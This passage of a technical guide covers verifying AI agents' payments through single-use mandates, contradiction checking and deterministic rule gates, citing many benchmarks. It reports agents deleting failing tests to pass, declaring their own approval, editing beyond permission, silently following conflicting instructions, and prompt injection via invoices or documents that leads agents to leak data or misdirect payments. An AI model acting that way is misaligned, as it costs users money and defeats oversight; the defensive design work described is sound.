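*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay staff, found that the AP2 specification at the time didn't require verifiers to enforce single use. The study simulated repeated payments and payments redirected to another merchant. A verifier that tested only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of them, while one that also compared each payment's context with the mandate and kept a register of used codes stopped them all. The design made this result almost certain,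 because the first verifier had no way to recognise a repeat. The timing result is more informative, with each check taking about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second. The register could delete codes once they expired.

The context check prevents a mandate from being used at the wrong merchant, even the first time, and the register of used codes prevents a second use at the right one. The context in the eBay design includes at least the task, agent, merchant and scope of the action. A payment checker should add the amount.

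Version 0.2 of AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This rule alone is a weak safeguard because the same specification describes the agent as a potential attacker, so the verifier should keep its own register.

The design by He and Yu marks an approval as used just before the action starts. If the system crashes between these two steps, the payment never goes out and the user has to approve it again. Marking the approval afterwards would risk paying twice, which is usually worse. In one test, eight processes tried to use the same approval at once, and only one succeeded. That test ran on a single computer. A service spread over several machines would need a shared register that also ensures each approval is used only once.

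If a payment request gets no reply, the bank may have refused it, or it may have paid Anna and the confirmation may have been lost. The checker keeps the approval marked as used and the 320 euros in the running total while it looks up the payment's reference number at the bank. It asks the user for a new approval only if the bank has no payment with that number.

### The agent's own statement of consent

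An agent may add an argument such as `user_approved=true` to a tool call, or write that the user has agreed, but neither should count as approval. The agent may have misread an earlier reply, or repeated a line in an invoice about the payment already being authorised. The rule from He and Yu is that an agent may supply evidence but can't declare its own requirements met.

AP2 applies the same principle in its architecture by requiring that the screen that obtains consent not run on a language model and that the agent have no access to the key that signs mandates. The household checker can do this on a smaller scale by taking the amount, payee and account directly from the pending tool call, showing them to the user, and storing the answer with a unique number. If the agent wrote the question itself, it could ask "Shall I pay Anna's invoice?" and then send 3,200 euros. A "yes" typed in the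 chat can count as approval if the surrounding program, rather than the model, records who typed it and which payment it answers.

Even a genuine approval leaves the other constraints in force, so agreeing to 320 euros doesn't let the agent take the money from savings.

### The cost of asking

If an agent asks for approval of every payment, people may stop reading the requests. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this approval fatigue and describe users who click "approve" by reflex. They offer no measurements, so the size of the effect in payments is unknown. They recommend blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

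Asking users to approve fewer payments can catch more errors. Suppose users notice 30% of wrong payments when the checker asks about every payment, but 90% of the wrong payments it asks about when it asks only about large payments and new payees. Asking less then catches more errors if over a third of all wrong payments are large or go to new payees, since 0.30/0.90 = 1/3. These percentages are invented, but a builder can measure the real ones by occasionally showing users a deliberately wrong request that the system will never carry out.

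For convenience, European Commission rules also let banks skip strong authentication for small payments, payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. The last two exemptions could let household errors through. If Anna is on the trusted list, the bank need not ask the user before paying her 4,000 euros or before the agent moves savings into the household account. The checker therefore can't assume that the bank will ask the user to confirm an important transaction.

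It also cannot leave the decision to the agent. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including a shop and a payment service. A language model played the user and answered from a fixed list of facts. In 102 of the tasks, the agent had to get confirmation under certain conditions. In one, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the agent has to tell the user that the amount doesn't match the total price.

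To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and ask every required question. Qwen 3.7 Max had the best result on the confirmation tasks, at 67.7%, compared with 60.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.8% for GPT-5.5. Each scenario came in three versions, and no agent succeeded on all three in more than 41.2% of scenarios. These results are for agents that wrote code to operate the apps. Agents that called the tools one by one did worse, with a best result of 43.1%. Newer models may do better.

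When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all the user's answers in advance, it still failed 21.9% of the full set of 516 tasks, so some of these failures were not caused by a failure to ask. But on the tasks they failed, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the required questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Agents that asked more often did not reliably succeed more often.

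Chen and colleagues also report that some agents never noticed they needed to ask, and others invented the missing answer. Some got a useful reply but then forgot an earlier requirement, or asked several questions at once and confused the answers. A payment checker can avoid much of this by using the grant to decide when to ask, and by asking about one payment at a time. If the user approves Anna's 320 euros and refuses a 280-euro bill from the gardener, each answer is attached to a single stored request, so the agent cannot mix them up.

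## Finding contradictions when instructions are combined, restated or revised

The list of constraints grows as a task goes on. A second message adds a limit, a company policy adds another, and a summary rewords both. Any of these can leave the agent with instructions that contradict each other.

### Which contradictions a comparison of fields can settle

The usual starting point is the classification in *Finding Contradictions in Text* by de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008). They call two sentences contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true at the same time. They collected 131 real examples, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and sorted them into seven types. The household examples here are new.

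| Type | Share | Household example | Can comparing fields settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 29.0% | "At most 400 euros" / "At least 500 euros" | Yes |
| Lexical | 21.4% | "Pay Anna in full" / "Hold some back until she fixes the logo" | Only if both become amounts |
| Negation | 17.6% | "Use savings" / "Do not use savings" | Yes |
| World knowledge | 13.0% | "Pay Anna directly" / "Use savings", at a bank that allows no outside payments from savings | Only if the record includes the bank's rule |
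| Antonym | 9.2% | "Allow payments to Anna" / "Forbid payments to Anna" | Yes, if both verbs set the same field |
| Factive or modal | 6.9% | "You must ask first" / "You need not ask first" | Yes for obligations |
| Structure | 3.1% | "From savings to household" / "From household to savings" | Yes, for a single transfer |

A factive contradiction depends on a verb that implies whether something happened. "I forgot to approve the invoice" contradicts "I approved the invoice" without containing a "not". Comparing extracted fields would miss this contradiction unless the extractor recorded "forgot to approve" as "did not approve".

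Numeric, negation and antonym cases made up 56% of the real examples. De Marneffe and colleagues considered them the easy ones, but their program still raised false alarms on numbers. It flagged two sentences about Nike as contradictory because one reported 32% growth in profit and the other 12% growth in orders. The object and scope fields of a constraint record prevent this mistake, so "at most 400 euros" for Anna's invoice isn't treated as conflicting with "at least 500 euros" for the rent.

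Instructions also need a different definition of contradiction, since an order is neither true nor false. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of company policies, provides a suitable one: two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both.

### Intervals, sets and loops

A limit on an amount is an interval of permitted values. "At least 500" permits everything from 500 upwards, "at most 400" permits everything from 0 to 400, and the two have no value in common:

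$$[500,\infty)\cap[0,400]=\varnothing$$

When several limits apply to the same amount, the program compares the highest minimum with the lowest maximum. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, the limits contradict each other. If the two are equal, only that value is allowed, unless a limit excludes it, which is also a contradiction. For example, "at least 400" and "at most 400" allow only 400, while "over 400" and "at most 400" allow no value.

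Permissions can be checked the same way, by treating them as sets. "Only from the household account" permits one account and "not from the household account" permits all the others, so the two sets have no account in common.

For this test to work, the record must also include the main task, because an agent can obey every ban by doing nothing. For example, "Do not use the household account" and "do not touch savings" may leave the agent no account to pay from, but the instructions contradict each other only if the user also wants Anna paid.

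Comparing constraints two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose the user owes Anna 240 euros and the gardener 200, wants both paid in full, and sets a total of 400 for the week. With $a$ for Anna's payment and $g$ for the gardener's:

$$a\ge 240,\qquad g\ge 200,\qquad a+g\le 400$$

Instructions can contradict each other even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose an agent is told to pay Anna's bill of 240 euros, pay the gardener's bill of 200 euros, and spend no more than 400 euros in total. It can follow any two of these instructions but not all three, because the bills add up to 440 euros. Checking pairs is enough when every limit applies to the same amount, since any contradiction will show up between the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. It is no longer enough once a constraint links two amounts, as the spending limit does here.

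Order constraints can fail in the same way. Any two of the instructions "ask me before you pay", "pay before you book the courier" and "book the courier before you ask me" can be followed together, but all three cannot. A program can detect this by drawing an arrow from each earlier step to the later one and looking for a loop. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such loops in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* to measure how often language models' answers about dates and places contradict one another.

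### What a solver adds

A satisfiability solver handles all these cases with one method. It takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make them all true. The basic kind, a SAT solver, works with yes-or-no variables. An SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, also does arithmetic, so it can take the three payment constraints as written. It returns either values that satisfy them or the answer "unsatisfiable".

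When a set of constraints can't all be satisfied, many solvers can also return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that conflict on their own. If the user has given twelve instructions, the core might contain only the two bills and the weekly total, so the checker can show the user just those three. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs the solver again after every new statement, so the first failure identifies the statement that caused it. If a solver doesn't return a core, the method approximates one by removing constraints until the rest can all be satisfied.

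*MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 to check sequences of tool calls. It models a fixed number of steps, in which each tool's conditions must hold before its call and its effects hold afterwards. Z3 then searches for a sequence that obeys the written policy but breaks a tool's conditions. This would catch a policy that requires a receipt before payment when the bank's tool issues receipts only after payment.

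The solver's answer depends on correct formulas, and many of the errors come from extraction. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) tested a constraint method on dialogues about tasks such as bookings. It was 91.6% accurate with values from the dataset's annotations and 75.9% accurate when GPT-4o extracted the values. Accuracy was 79% when the constraints were applied only locally, without the context of the whole dialogue. Software requirements show a similar pattern. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a solver with a language model. Every conflict it reported was real (precision 1.00), but it missed about one in six of the real conflicts (recall 0.83).

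One remedy is to translate each instruction into formal rules more than once. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model writes five formal versions of each requirement and a solver tests whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver returns a value for which they give different results, such as a temperature of 33 °C, and the model uses it to rewrite the requirement. For the instruction "ask me before anything above 250", the same method could find the case of two 190-euro transfers for one invoice, which need approval only if the limit applies to the invoice total. A payment checker should ask the user to decide that case instead of letting the model choose.

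Five versions can also share the same mistake, especially with small words. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, point out that people routinely read "if" as "only if". Given the instruction "if the invoice is under 250, pay without asking", most people would expect the agent to ask before paying an invoice of 300. The literal formula doesn't cover that invoice, so a solver would not flag paying it without asking. Their argument concerns fact-checking and rests on earlier work in linguistics and psychology, but the same risk applies to instructions. The extractor should record the implied rule as a separate constraint and mark it as inferred.

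### Natural language inference and language models

Detecting contradictions that depend on wording or world knowledge requires a model that can interpret text. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling how one sentence relates to another. Suppose the first sentence is "Anna gets at most 400 euros". "Anna gets at most 500 euros" is an entailment, because it must be true if the first sentence is. "Anna gets 600 euros" is a contradiction, and "Anna gets paid on Friday" is neutral. A trained classifier predicts the label from the two texts without explicit arithmetic. One such model failed to fix the drift guard.

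General language models can also find contradictions when prompted, but their results vary widely. Lin and colleagues described a fictional map by giving as many relative positions as there were objects. Placing the objects takes one fewer, so the extra position could contradict the others, and in this test it did. The models could either infer the relative position of two objects or report the inconsistency. OpenAI's o4-mini reported it in 98.95% of 380 samples and o1-mini in 91.32%, compared with 58.42% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.00% for GPT-4o.

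The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance, but the 99% score is less informative than it seems. The published scores cover only contradictory descriptions, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would get 100%. The 380 samples may also be many questions about very few descriptions, since the paper's map has 20 objects, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs.

A newer test shows that the weakness persists in smaller models whose weights anyone can download. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) gave sixteen such models chains of premises that contained a contradiction. Five small models without reasoning training never detected it. They usually followed the chain to its end and answered "True". Two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, failed almost completely. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95%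 threshold. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which may well do much better. But a builder who runs a small model locally to save money shouldn't expect it to detect that three payments together exceed a budget, which a solver would find every time.

### When a text restates a constraint

Checking that a restatement is faithful takes more than checking that it doesn't contradict the original. If a summary changes "at most 400 euros" to "at most 500 euros", the two limits are consistent because a payment of up to 400 euros satisfies both, but the new limit also allows a payment of 450. The checker therefore has to test whether the restatement permits anything that the original forbids. To establish that the two are equivalent, it also has to test whether the original permits anything that the restatement forbids.

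Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, compared ways of finding changes in meaning when technical requirements are restated. For example, a translation might turn "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" into "should respond within 50 microseconds". A program generated 300 requirements from templates and made 890 variants. Of these, 748 changed something, such as a number, a unit, a "not" or the strength of an obligation, and 142 were faithful paraphrases. All the methods that used a language model used GPT-4o-mini.

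| Method | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Extract fields with text patterns and compare them | 0.898 | 0.474 |
| The same, with a language model filling the gaps | 0.918 | 0.501 |
| Ask a language model once, with six worked examples | 0.983 | 0.888 |
| Ask a language model and show it the field differences | 0.926 | 0.411 |
| Eight agents in sequence, with fixed rules in place of the language model | 0.898 | 0.474 |

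The sixth method translates the text back into the original language and compares the fields. Ahir gives no score for it.

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the better measure here. With $TP$ for changed texts flagged, $FN$ for changed texts missed, $TN$ for faithful texts passed and $FP$ for faithful texts flagged, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

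A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. F1 ignores the faithful texts that a method correctly passes, and 84% of these variants contained a change, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.913, higher than the text patterns got. The two scores imply that the patterns missed about 100 of the 748 changes and wrongly flagged about 47 of the 142 faithful texts. The single model call made about 26 mistakes in total.

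Field comparison probably scored poorly mainly because of errors in extracting the fields from the sentences. The patterns caught 95% of reversed statements and 92% of changed obligations, but only 55% of the eleven swapped names. When the patterns and the language model disagreed about a number, unit or obligation, giving priority to the patterns raised the MCC from 0.277 to 0.501. The best-scoring method also had an advantage, because its six examples covered several of the kinds of change in the test. Limits on the model service forced the fourth method to fall back on the patterns in about 200 cases.

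On pairs of ordinary sentences from a multilingual version of PAWS, the simple prompt's MCC fell sharply to 0.451, about the same as the 0.459 for the prompt that also included the field differences. The patterns alone scored −0.098, worse than guessing, because those sentences contain few limits or obligations to extract. To check an agent's summaries, it seems sensible to compare the fields the checker already has on record and use a language model for the remaining wording.

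### When policies come from several documents

An organisation's rules may fill a hundred documents by different authors, and nobody knows in advance which clauses to compare. The personnel policies of a local government body, one of the collections in CLASH, had 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million possible pairs.

The method that As Sami and colleagues built has two stages. A language model first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it covers and whom it applies to. An embedding model then finds the clauses most similar to each one. Similarity is useful here, because two clauses that contradict each other usually share a topic. To favour true opposites, the language model also invents a clause $h(c)$ that would contradict clause $c$, and the program ranks each candidate $x$ by

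$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\tfrac12\cos(e_c,e_x)+\tfrac12\cos(e_{h(c)},e_x)$$

where $e$ is the embedding. Keeping the best 25 for each clause left about 31,000 pairs, and a quick screening by a small model reduced these to 490. In the second stage, a stronger model reads each pair with the five clauses before and after each side, where exceptions often stand.

The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the government policies. When given the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 found 76 of the contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. Without that context, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. Its F1 score with context was 0.840, compared with 0.611 for a natural language inference (NLI) model that read only the pairs. On a university's regulations, the scores were 0.869 and 0.469. GPT-5.1's precision is somewhat overstated because the count left out pairs in which a planted clause matched an unrelated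 real one.

Conflicts between documents were much harder to find than conflicts within one. On the government policies, the models that verified the pairs found 82% to 94% of planted contradictions within a single document and 55% to 59% of those across two. The method also compares clauses in pairs, so it can't find a three-way conflict like the one between the two bills and the weekly total. To look for such conflicts, a builder could extract the numerical limits from related clauses and pass them to a solver together.

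The method found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in personnel policies of the US Department of Defense. For example, two university policies require staff to use different forms for the same discrimination report. An agent given both policies would break one of them whichever form it sent.

### When the user changes their mind

If a user says "at most 400 euros" and an hour later "make it 300", the two limits differ because the user has replaced one with the other. Treating this as a conflict would produce a pointless question, and keeping both could leave the agent acting on the old one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, describe such changes as edits to a set of goals $G$. The user can add a goal, delete one, or replace $g$ with $g'$:

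$$G_{t+1}=(G_t\setminus\{g\})\cup\{g'\}$$

The IntentFlux benchmark turns tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics problems, into conversations in which a simulated user revises and withdraws requirements. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, completely solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they got the final request in one message. When they had to work out that request from a conversation with many revisions, they solved 18% to 26%.

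Revisions lowered scores much more than conversation length did. The average score, which gives partial credit, was 0.778 for the single message, 0.734 for a conversation without revisions, and 0.469 for one with the same number of turns and revisions. Summarizing the history didn't reliably help. On a set of conversations with fewer revisions, a model with the plain history scored 0.367, and two systems that condensed the history scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can preserve both the old value and the new one without making clear which applies.

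Zhang and colleagues then had a second model keep a list of the requirements still in force and remove any conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones. This raised the score to 0.467, but the list may not explain the whole gain, since a recap that used as many model calls did not score significantly differently. Supplying the correct final list gave 0.549, so an accurate record helps, but agents still make mistakes when they can see the old conversation.

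A payment checker avoids part of this problem by testing the tool call against the current record instead of relying on the agent's memory, but it still has to apply each edit to the right field. In the benchmark's tool-calling tasks, a common error was to put a new value into the wrong argument. In the household instruction, "make it 300" could refer to the cap of 400 or to the approval threshold of 250, and the second reading would let the agent pay 290 euros without asking. The checker should also cancel anything that depended on the old value. For example, if the user approved a payment of 380 euros and then lowers the cap to 300, the checker should cancel the approval.

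Only someone with authority over a constraint can revise it, so a line in an invoice stating that the limit is now 4,000 euros does not change the limit. When the user appears to raise a limit, it is worth asking them to confirm, because wrongly assuming an increase can cost money, whereas wrongly assuming a reduction usually leads only to an extra question.

### When a constraint stops governing the action

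A constraint can lose its force even when no one revises it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. According to the paper, a constraint has force only if it is available when the agent acts, attached to the authority for the action, testable against the action's effect, and traceable afterwards.

They distinguish five ways a constraint can lose its force, with examples from coding agents. In memory drift, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. In authority drift, one agent asks another to inspect a file, and the second treats the request as permission to edit the file. In information-flow drift, a secret key ends up in an internal message. In accountability drift, the log records a deletion but contains no evidence that anyone authorised it. In utility-induced drift,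 the agent weakens a constraint to succeed at the task, for instance by deleting a failing test.

A contradiction test can miss a dropped constraint, because a missing constraint can't conflict with anything. If the household agent tells a payment agent to "pay Anna's invoice of 320 euros", the message is consistent but omits the threshold of 250, so the checker has to compare the payment with the original record. Li and colleagues propose giving each constraint a signed record with a version, a scope, a priority and an expiry date. An agent that receives part of the task would get only the authority passed on to it, and every critical action would have to refer to the current version.

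The evidence covers only leaks of sensitive data and comes from replaying 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems with different filters. With no filter, 27.2% of final outputs leaked something, and 68.8% of runs leaked through internal messages or shared memory. Filtering the final output cut the output leak rate to 2.9% but left the internal rate unchanged. Checking every transfer between agents cut the internal rate to 4.6%. Because these were replays, the agents had no chance to react to the filters or find a way round them. The results do show that a check on the final output reveals little about what happened before it.

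### Who decides

Language models often recognise a conflict and carry on without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting requirements to 100 writing tasks, such as an e-mail of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. When simply asked to write the text, Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. The checker therefore has to look for contradictions itself and stop the action when it finds one, because the agent may follow one of the conflicting instructions without telling the user.

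Many instructions that seem to conflict can be obeyed together, so nobody has to choose between them. If a company caps payments at 300 euros and an employee caps them at 400, a payment of 300 or less obeys both. When no action obeys both instructions, a ranking set in advance may determine which one applies. For example, an employer's ban on a payee may override an employee's request to pay them. Li and colleagues recommend recording which constraints are mandatory, which can be overridden and which need a person's judgement.

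Without such a ranking, the decision belongs to whoever has authority over the constraints. The user can settle the conflict between the two bills and the weekly total, but the conflict between the two discrimination forms has to go to the office responsible for the policies, because an employee's answer wouldn't make either form valid. The checker should hold the payment and quote the conflicting instructions, for example: "Anna's bill is 240 euros and the gardener's is 200, but your limit for the week is 400. Which should change?" If a bill is due soon, the question should include the due date, because waiting could mean missing it. The checker then records the answer in place of the old constraint, so the same conflict doesn't come up again at the next payment.

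## Checking each tool call with explicit rules

Once the recorded constraints agree with one another, a program can test every payment against them. A rule gate is a deterministic program that runs after the agent has written a tool call and before the tool carries it out. It takes three inputs and returns one of three results:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{recorded state})\rightarrow\{\text{allow},\ \text{ask},\ \text{refuse}\}$$

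The recorded state includes the user's grant, the payments so far and the approvals the user has given. The same inputs always produce the same result. The test doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive sentence in an invoice can't change the outcome. It also takes little compute. In *NOMOS* (2026), a gate took about 3 microseconds per decision, whereas a language model doing the same job needed 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations.

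### A gate for the household payment

The payment tool in this example takes identifiers instead of names. Anna Keller is C-017, the household account is A-01 and savings is A-02.

```
check(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "pay":                         refuse "no rule covers this tool"
    g = state.grant(args.invoice)
    if g is missing or expired:               refuse "no valid grant"
    if args.payee != g.payee:                 refuse "wrong payee"
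    if args.from_account != g.from_account:   refuse "wrong source account"
    if args.currency != "EUR":                refuse "wrong currency"
    if args.amount <= 0:                      refuse "invalid amount"
    total = state.paid_or_pending(args.invoice) + args.amount
    if total > 400.00:                        refuse "over the cap"
    if total > state.billed(args.invoice):    refuse "more than the invoice"
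    if total > 250.00 and not state.approved(args):   ask
    allow
```

Suppose the March invoice is for 240 euros, the agent has paid nothing yet, and Anna Kessler is C-022. Four calls for that invoice then go through the gate as follows:

| Call | Test that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 240 euros to C-017 from A-01 | None fails, and the total is 240 | Allow |
| 4,000 euros to C-017 from A-01 | The total of 4,000 exceeds 400 | Refuse: over the cap |
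| 240 euros to C-022 from A-01 | C-022 is not C-017 | Refuse: wrong payee |
| 240 euros to C-017 from A-02 | A-02 is not A-01 | Refuse: wrong source account |

If the invoice were for 320 euros, a correct call would reach the last test and the gate would return "ask". If the user agrees, the surrounding program records the approval and runs the gate again. The tests that block a call run before the one that returns "ask", so the user never has to consider a payment that would exceed the cap.

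The gate stops at the first failed test. If a call to pay 4,000 euros to Kessler has both the wrong payee and the wrong amount, the gate returns only "wrong payee". The agent may then correct the payee and try to pay 4,000 euros to Keller, which also fails. Returning all the failed tests together would avoid that second failed call.

This gate only reads the state, so the surrounding program still has to reserve the amount and mark any approval as used in the same step as the decision. Other tools, even harmless ones such as a balance lookup, need their own rules because the gate refuses any tool without one.

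### Four gates at an airline service desk

The best evidence on simple gates comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by a language model. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a database, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Some of the airline tools don't enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a non-refundable ticket without reporting an error.

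Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the 50 airline tasks by hand. They block:

- cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown rule out
- baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy
- any change to the number of passengers
- changes to a record the agent hasn't read in the current session

Without the gates, 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, left the database wrong but caused no tool error. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with three times as many runs and different random seeds gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

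Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

Reddy and colleagues measured each gate's precision, the share of its refusals that stopped a change the correct solution also avoids. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were (5%). The other 40 blocked changes that the agent should have made. The overall success rate still went up despite these errors, so a builder has to audit each gate separately to find them.

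Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. Their figures don't fully support this, since removing it from a set of five candidate gates lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, which also had a precision of 100%. Some of these small differences may be noise.

With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain, because nobody repeated it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. If the stronger models released since then break the airline's rules less often, the gates will improve their success less, but a forbidden cancellation will still fail the same test whichever model requests it.

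There are two other reasons for caution. The gates came from the same policy that the 50 tasks test, and there was no separate set of tasks to try them on. They also help only where the tool itself is permissive. In the benchmark's retail part, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, and adding gates reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. That drop could be chance, but a mistake in one gate did block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A builder should therefore find out what each tool already refuses. A bank will usually refuse an overdraft, for example, but it cannot know about the user's cap of 400 euros.

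### Rules that need history

The household gate looks up a few stored facts, such as the total paid so far. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier and in what order. AGENT-C, a system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a small language for such rules, with words such as "before" and "after". Under one of its rules for an online shop, the agent can open a customer's order only if it has already looked up the customer by e-mail address, the lookup succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to that customer.

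The household approval rule has the same form. For every payment at a time $t$ that takes the total above 250 euros, there must be an earlier approval with the same details:

$$\forall t\,\big[\mathrm{pay}_t\wedge \mathrm{total}_t>250\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, t'<t:\ \mathrm{approval}_{t'}\wedge \mathrm{details}_{t'}=\mathrm{details}_t\big]$$

The formula doesn't make an approval single-use, so the checker has to enforce that separately.

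AGENT-C adds the proposed call to the history, translates the history and the rules into logic, and uses the solver Z3 to look for a continuation that satisfies every rule. If there is none, the call breaks a rule. Continuations matter for rules that use "after". For example, if an agent must close a file after opening it, opening the file doesn't break the rule, because the agent can still close it.

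Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and added tasks in which a customer pushes for something forbidden. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93.0% of ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of the adversarial ones. With AGENT-C, it followed the policy in all of them. The share of ordinary tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5.

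AGENT-C's perfect compliance follows largely from its design, since it blocks any call that breaks a rule as written. But the written rules can differ from the policy. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The published rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so a refund to somebody else's gift card would pass and count as compliant unless another rule or the tool itself blocked it.

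AGENT-C's consent record is also too weak for payments, because Kamath and colleagues gave the agent itself a tool that adds the user's approval to the history.

A single rule about the order of calls can be effective without a solver. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to make an agent complete a verification step before it changes any data. One design blocked every call that would change data until verification succeeded. None of the 467 such calls ran before verification, and task success was 0.490, about the same as the 0.462 without the block. The other design limited which actions the agent could take at each stage of the conversation. It let through about as many unauthorised changes as having no control, and task success fell to 0.200.

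Some rules depend on where information came from. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each item to the ones that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. This one stops an agent from leaking secrets on the orders of a document it has read:

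```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE denies action `a` if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Under two more rules, an item is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted item. The second rule refers to itself, so it follows dependencies back through any number of steps.

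Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then opens a confidential file and tries to e-mail an outsider. The call to the e-mail tool may look ordinary, but the graph links it to both files, so FORGE blocks it. In five trials of a similar attack, an agent with only a written warning leaked the data every time. With FORGE, the agent never leaked the data and still completed the harmless version of the task five times out of five.

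Palumbo and colleagues also wrote Datalog rules for the tau2-bench airline tasks. With these rules, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The GPT-5.2 result makes the unrepeated result from Reddy and colleagues more credible, because a different team got a similar gain with its own rules. The median check took less than a millisecond.

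The main weakness of tracking influence is that it can count too many actions as influenced by untrusted content. A language model receives the whole conversation at once, so FORGE treats each message the model writes as depending on everything before it. Once the agent reads one untrusted page, everything it does afterwards counts as tainted.

The effect shows up in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. All the agents in this comparison also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

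| Rules | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block important actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The third set of rules is the better model for a payment checker. An agent has to read Anna's invoice to pay it, so a ban on paying after reading untrusted text would block the task. A more sensible rule would require the payee's account number to come from the user's saved contacts.

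### Trusted facts, missing facts and refusals

Rules must compare the amount and payee that the agent puts in a tool call with values from a source the agent can't change. In one tau2-bench task, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs because the cancellation gate takes the facts from the database and ignores what the customer says. Agents without the gates handled it correctly in at most 1 of 16.

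Databases don't contain every fact a rule needs. One of the FORGE airline rules blocks a booking with bags unless the customer asked for bags, and the system has to work out from the conversation whether they did. If it misreads the conversation, the rule will give the wrong answer every time.

A gate also checks only the calls that pass through it. FORGE intercepts calls to the agent's tools and to common web libraries, but code that opened a direct network connection would bypass it. If the household agent can run scripts and has the bank password, a gate on the payment tool gives little protection. It is safest to keep the password from the agent and have the gate add it to the calls it approves.

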